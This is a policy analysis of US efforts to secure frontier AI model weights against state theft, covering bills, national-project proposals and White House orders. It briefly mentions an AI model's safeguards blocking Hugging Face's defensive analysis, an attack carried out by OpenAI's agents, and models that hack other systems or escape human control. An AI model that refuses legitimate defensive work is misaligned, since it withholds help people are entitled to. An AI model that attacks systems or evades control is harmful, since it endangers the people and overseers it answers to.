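In letters dated September 30, Khanna asked five AI companies about attempts to steal their weights. He also wrote that a country's national security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies, according to Alper. None of the five immediately responded to Alper's request for comment.

Khanna's questions go further than the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty because they include failed attempts to steal weights. If a company reported blocking twenty attacks on its weights in a year, Congress would know the threat was real even if no thief had succeeded. If it reported none, that might mean that nobody had tried or that the company had failed to notice, and Congress would need to know how the company looked for intruders to tell which.

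Khanna is in the minority, so his letter cannot force companies to answer, but he can make his case in hearings. At one held by the House select committee on China, he asked whether distillation was the main way China would illicitly acquire advanced models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called distillation a major issue but also pointed to access to computing power. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to President Trump, instead raised the theft of weights, a worry both parties share despite their different concerns about AI companies. He said the United States was "not in a position to safeguard" weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the exchange published by Select Committee Democrats.

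### What sponsors say the rules are for

Most sponsors justify their proposals by pointing to dangerous uses of AI and do not predict when AGI will arrive. SB 1047's legislative findings warned that future models could help create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberweapons. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code also address misuse and AI that escapes human control. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States in the lead and "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. When Trahan presented an earlier draft in June, she said AI's threats to national security, safety and jobs "are here", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Gottheimer wants his testing bill to prevent cyberattacks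 and weapons misuse, and said it would help the country "win the race the right way", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer and three other House members, from both parties, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in June 2025, mainly to counter theft by foreign states. His office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) states that the bill's purpose is to defend American technology against "our foreign adversaries". The bill would have the National Security Agency write a security "playbook" for advanced AI. PYMNTS reports that the playbook in the Senate version included procedures for protecting weights, controls on network access and measures against insiders and spies. Section 6601 of the defence act gives the agency much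 the same task.

Commercial loss is a smaller part of the case for these measures. The House Judiciary Committee examined the theft of AI trade secrets in May 2025. Nicholas Andersen, a former cybersecurity official in the first Trump administration, told the committee that the government might need to start treating AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2025). A company can already use trade-secret law against a thief, as in the Ding case, but only after it has discovered the theft.

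The 2026 defence act set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI and AGI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would go further. It would have officials prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI and the "core insights" behind it, and assess the value of a secure government project to build AGI. This comes closest to Aschenbrenner's argument, but filing an amendment does not make it part of the bill.

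A sponsor's reason for requiring security affects how much of it the sponsor can justify. A lawmaker who worries about terrorists, or one who expects gradual diffusion, can support something like SL3 without any view on AGI. Protection against the most capable states costs much more, and a sponsor who wants it must explain why a delay of perhaps six months is worth that cost. Most of the bills leave the level of security to companies or regulators, so their sponsors can avoid the question.

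### Objections about cost and open models

Opponents of SB 1047, including OpenAI, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Legislators cannot easily test this claim without measurements of how much security slows research. Section 1513 deals with this uncertainty by requiring the Secretary of Defense to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of better security. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues that Pentagon contracts will give suppliers a commercial reason to build better defences. Companies can refuse these contracts if the requirements are too expensive, which limits both the provision's cost to them and the protection it provides.

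The cost of a security measure also affects whether a fine would persuade a developer to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, or $365 million a year. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on AI development, and a required measure slows the work by 10 per cent, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Paying the fine would then be cheaper than complying. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, and for measures this expensive the court order would matter more than the fine.

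Critics also said that SB 1047 would discourage companies from publishing their weights, because developers might be held responsible for what others did with modified versions. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the best-known critics to make this argument, which concerned the bill's liability and shutdown provisions more than its security duty. The FRONTIER Act applies its security duty only to "nonpublic" weights. A developer could still publish a model, but would have to release a report on its risks before or at the same time.

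In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. They argued that relying on closed models was not inherently safe because they could be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That month, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards interfered, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. This is a good reason to let defenders use open models, but the companies' warning that closed models can be breached is also a reason to secure them better.

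A harder conflict arises if the law requires one company to protect a closed model from theft by states but lets another publish an equally capable model, which a thief could download instead. The European code largely avoids this by exempting models worse than the best open one from its security duty. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, so a developer could have to keep protecting an old model after better ones were available to everyone.

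### What the new majorities make likelier

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The first result is likely to be more investigations. Democrats and allied groups have signalled that they will look into whether AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has promised to investigate the Trump administration and Nvidia's leadership over chip exports. If the House renews the select committee on China and Khanna becomes its chairman, he will be much better placed to get answers to his letters.

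New laws are more likely to require testing, audits and incident reports than a particular level of weight security. Lieu, who becomes chairman of the House Democratic caucus in January, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his kill-switch bill before the current session ends. He is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", Broadband Breakfast reports. Gottheimer wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure. The plans they have described would not require laboratories to reach anything like RAND's SL4.

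Rep. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this provision is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, complained that the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version is stricter than California's law on reporting stolen weights, but it would stop California from going further. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

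According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, Trahan also plans audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor could then find out whether an unreleased model was speeding up a company's research. A state deciding whether to steal the model would want to know this most, so the audit reports would need strong protection too. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

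Democrats cannot pass these bills over President Trump's objections on their own. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They also usually need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than they have. Trump has repeatedly played down warnings about AI and prefers voluntary standards. Weight security has supporters in both parties, and Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so an amendment to that act may have a better chance than a separate bill. Congress used that route for Section 1513, but its requirements apply only to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon.

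## Proposals for government to protect the laboratories

A company required by law to protect its weights still has to work out how, often without knowing what methods foreign intelligence services use. Some people therefore want the government to do part of the work itself. Their proposals range from bringing the most advanced AI research into a national project to offering help that companies are free to refuse. The US government had taken roughly the second approach by December 2026.

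### A national project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he doubted that companies could keep China out on their own. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), he expected startling demonstrations or attacks to alert the security agencies and lead officials to consider steps that had seemed outrageous, from locking down the laboratories to nationalising their research. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

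Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. They spent a year studying how a project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) could work or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former government hackers and constitutional lawyers, and inspected a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers.

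Their most specific evidence about weights comes from a former OpenAI researcher. He described two flaws in the company's systems, one that gave access to its most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. He said the company's security staff and managers knew about the flaws but didn't fix them for months, and he did not know whether anyone had done so since.

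The data centre, which had cost about $2 billion, was also easy to damage. One of the soldiers thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris estimate that preventing such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They argue that sabotage can lead to theft, because if a state destroyed a company's best-protected data centre during a race, the company would have to stop work or move it somewhere less secure.

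Other weaknesses are in the equipment. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers. These chips keep running when the server is off and could give an intruder deep access to it. At a demonstration, Harris and Harris also watched hackers work out the design of a small AI model from the electricity its hardware used.

Readers can check little of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version blacks out many technical details, which makes sense if the attacks work. The broader claims have weaker support. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, based on the judgement of former officials and other insiders. They also repeat a claim from their earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no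 confirmed public case as of December 2025. The OpenAI flaws are stronger evidence that theft was possible than the anonymous claims are that it happened often.

### What Harris and Harris would build

Harris and Harris want the government to be ready to build a new data centre, far from any city, that would draw at least a gigawatt of power. Gas turbines could supply three to five gigawatts if the site were exempt from environmental rules. The servers would stand well away from the walls so that spies outside could not pick up their stray signals. Researchers would also move into secure buildings to protect algorithmic secrets.

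The Department of Energy would supervise the project, since it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large construction work. The companies would run the research, while the department oversaw security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Most of the specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work from day to day.

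Paying for all this would be difficult. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Harris and Harris would let private investors pay for making the models more capable and share the profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund.

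Harris and Harris would also have intelligence agencies disrupt Chinese AI projects and hunt for spies from the first day, because the former operatives they consulted thought no project could survive on defence alone. They want security in place before American research speeds up, since China could otherwise steal each advance.

Several of the recommendations do not require a national project. The National Security Agency could test the companies' defences, and the government could regularly tell the companies which attacks to expect. It could also help pay for tools that make secure research faster and less awkward. These measures are much closer to what the government later offered.

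### Military-grade security for the riskiest models

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes less state control than a full Manhattan Project, which he doubts is necessary. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, has written about the harm that government secrecy does, but he thinks the most dangerous models justify secrecy. He would leave the companies in charge of their research, subject to three sets of rules.

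Low-risk models would face almost no regulation. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety information and undergo evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new methods. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need government vetting, clearance and continuing security training.

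Like Aschenbrenner, Arnold wants the work to start early, and in August 2025 he thought the best models were only months from human ability. His evidence for the companies' weaknesses comes largely from Harris and Harris, so his article adds little independent support for their findings.

The thresholds would be hard to set. Arnold would assign a model to the top tier for abilities such as making decisions by itself or planning strategically, and he would have a task force of company executives, scientists and security officials set the thresholds. Many ordinary commercial models can already do some of these things. If the threshold were too low, companies might have to withdraw profitable products, since a state secret can hardly be sold to the public. If it were too high, a company might learn that it needed a military-grade site only after training the model. Arnold's tiers would therefore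 have the same problem as Anthropic's conditional promises unless the government built secure sites before any model reached the top tier.

He expects resistance from people who favour light regulation, and suggests presenting the spending as a joint investment by government and industry. Joint investment could help with the cost, but it would not replace the income from a product a company could no longer sell.

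### What the government has done

In October 2024, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum that described AI as an "era-defining technology". President Biden made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, and told the intelligence agencies to identify the most likely ways foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain. He counted model weights among the assets that would make a model much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use. The memorandum offered companies help but did not require them to reach any particular level of security.

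In May 2025 OpenAI transferred the weights of its model o3 to Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, so that government scientists could use it on a supercomputer there. The transfer showed that a company could run a finished model inside a government site. It did not protect the copies on OpenAI's commercial servers, and it gave the government one more copy to guard. OpenAI had released o3 to customers the month before, so the transfer did not test how to protect an unreleased model.

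Two months later, President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for new standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but only for military and intelligence work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. None required a company to secure its own research to that standard.

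Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar order (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models, but the final order cut this to 30 days after industry objected.

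The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) declares it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its later sections don't tell companies how to do that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Most of the order's instructions concern the attacks. Agencies must strengthen government networks and help find software flaws, and prosecutors must give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which would not cover a spy who copied weights without using AI.

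Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires protection against hackers and insiders during this period, but it creates no licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. In September, outside groups still could not read the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot judge how well the government will protect the models it receives.

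The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum three days after the order, contained the most useful offer for weight security. It gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, join in simulated attacks, improve the security of data centres, and support research that companies could not do alone. These measures cover much of what Harris and Harris recommended short of a national project.

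A company can decline all of it, and a partner does not have to reach SL4 or any other level. The memorandum also asks for a plan to build highly secure computing centres, but these would be for the government's own AI work. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. However, Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also stresses its instructions to guard leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

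On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

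The accord's controls are meant to stop a company's AI from doing harm. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems, but does not mention model theft. An auditor could also check weight security, but the companies have not promised that. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government will not appoint the auditors.

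Those auditors might also lack information. Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations did not have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He meant tests for dangerous abilities, but an auditor without a clearance would also struggle to judge defences against attacks that the government keeps secret.

### When a crash programme makes sense

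People who expect superintelligence within a few years have the best reason to accept the cost of a national project, but the time it takes to build one limits how much it can help them. Harris and Harris collected these estimates in early 2025.

| Part of the work | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Raising a laboratory to about SL4 | At least 1.5 to 2 years |
| Building a data centre | Can be well over a year |
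| Building large gas power plants | 5 to 7 years, or just over 2 without delays from permits and supplies |
| Moving the supply of key parts to the United States or its allies | Years |

Let A be the number of years until a model exists that a state would make its greatest effort to steal. Let B be the time a crash programme needs, and N the time the same work takes at an ordinary pace. The crash programme is ready in time, and the ordinary one is not, only if

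B ≤ A < N

If B is two years and N is six, a programme that began in December 2026 would be worth rushing for a danger that arrived between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could build the same site without emergency powers. For someone who expects it in 2027, the new site would not be ready in time, though it could still protect later models, so that person should put more effort into improving the buildings and networks that companies already use. Harris and Harris accept that the country might have to improve existing facilities in this way if it recognised the danger late, and that moving chip production home would matter less if superintelligence came within two years.

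They also tell readers with longer timelines that the money would not be wasted if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, because people would still want the power plants, chips and data centres. This is a good argument for the ordinary infrastructure, but it does not justify sabotaging Chinese laboratories or keeping researchers under surveillance, which would have drawbacks from the start and little commercial use.

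Justifying voluntary help takes much less confidence about when AGI will arrive. A warning about a hacking group is useful to a company whether AGI is two or twenty years away. Trump's measures give no date for AGI, and the accord's title is not a forecast either. Business Standard reports that on the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

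### Who would control a protected model

If a national project succeeded, a few people would control an extraordinarily powerful technology. Security would make this worse, because fewer people would know what the project was doing. Harris and Harris, who raise this problem themselves, want several leaders to approve major decisions, as in the control of nuclear weapons. They also want overseers to talk directly to researchers, who would have legal protection if they reported abuses. They admit that nobody has experience designing such a system.

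Harris and Harris reply that a private company with superintelligence would also concentrate power, in the hands of its executives. That is true, but several companies compete today, and the proposal would concentrate investment in a single project. This would remove the check that competition now provides before the new checks had been shown to work.

Milder forms of government involvement also affect who controls the models. The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. A copy of the weights on a government computer, like that of o3 at Los Alamos, would make this easier. The company would have less power to stop a use it objected to, and the government would have more weights to protect.

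The government still depends heavily on the companies. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States cannot replicate the technology it is buying. Officials could take over a laboratory's buildings, but they would need its researchers to stay.

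### The loss of foreign researchers

Many of those researchers might not qualify for a clearance. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of such staff were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese citizens. Excluding many of them would slow the project and reduce its lead.

Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including American citizens of Chinese descent, through their relatives and property in China. They acknowledge that excluding such people would deprive the project of talent and raise constitutional problems. A rule based on ancestry would also punish researchers for what another government might do to their families. Harris and Harris would expand a programme that lets foreigners work at national laboratories, and use private firms for faster and more thorough background checks. These measures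 could let the project keep more people, but it would still need rules for those who failed the checks.

### The government's own secrets

The original Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. More recently, as Brundage notes, hackers took millions of security-clearance applications. In December 2020 the Department of Energy, which Harris and Harris would put in charge, found that hackers had entered its networks through altered software from a supplier. The department said the intruders reached only business networks and did not affect its essential security work. If so, the case supports keeping the most valuable systems separate, but it also shows that a government department can miss an intruder.

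The stronger argument for involving the government is that its agencies know how states attack, because they carry out such operations themselves and can see classified evidence that companies cannot. One former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he would not trust an AI chip to withstand a state unless the National Security Agency or the CIA had helped design it. An agency could provide that help without owning the laboratory.

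### Provoking China

A national project would use too much electricity to hide. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American site. They see this as a reason to act first, and argue that a private company approaching superintelligence would provoke China anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same danger but would leave data centres unfortified.

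China might react to a private company's progress, but it would have more reason to attack a government project whose stated aim was a lasting advantage over it. The planned sabotage of Chinese laboratories would provoke China further, even if the American site never produced superintelligence. A government could build the site without the sabotage, but Harris and Harris think defences alone would not keep China out.
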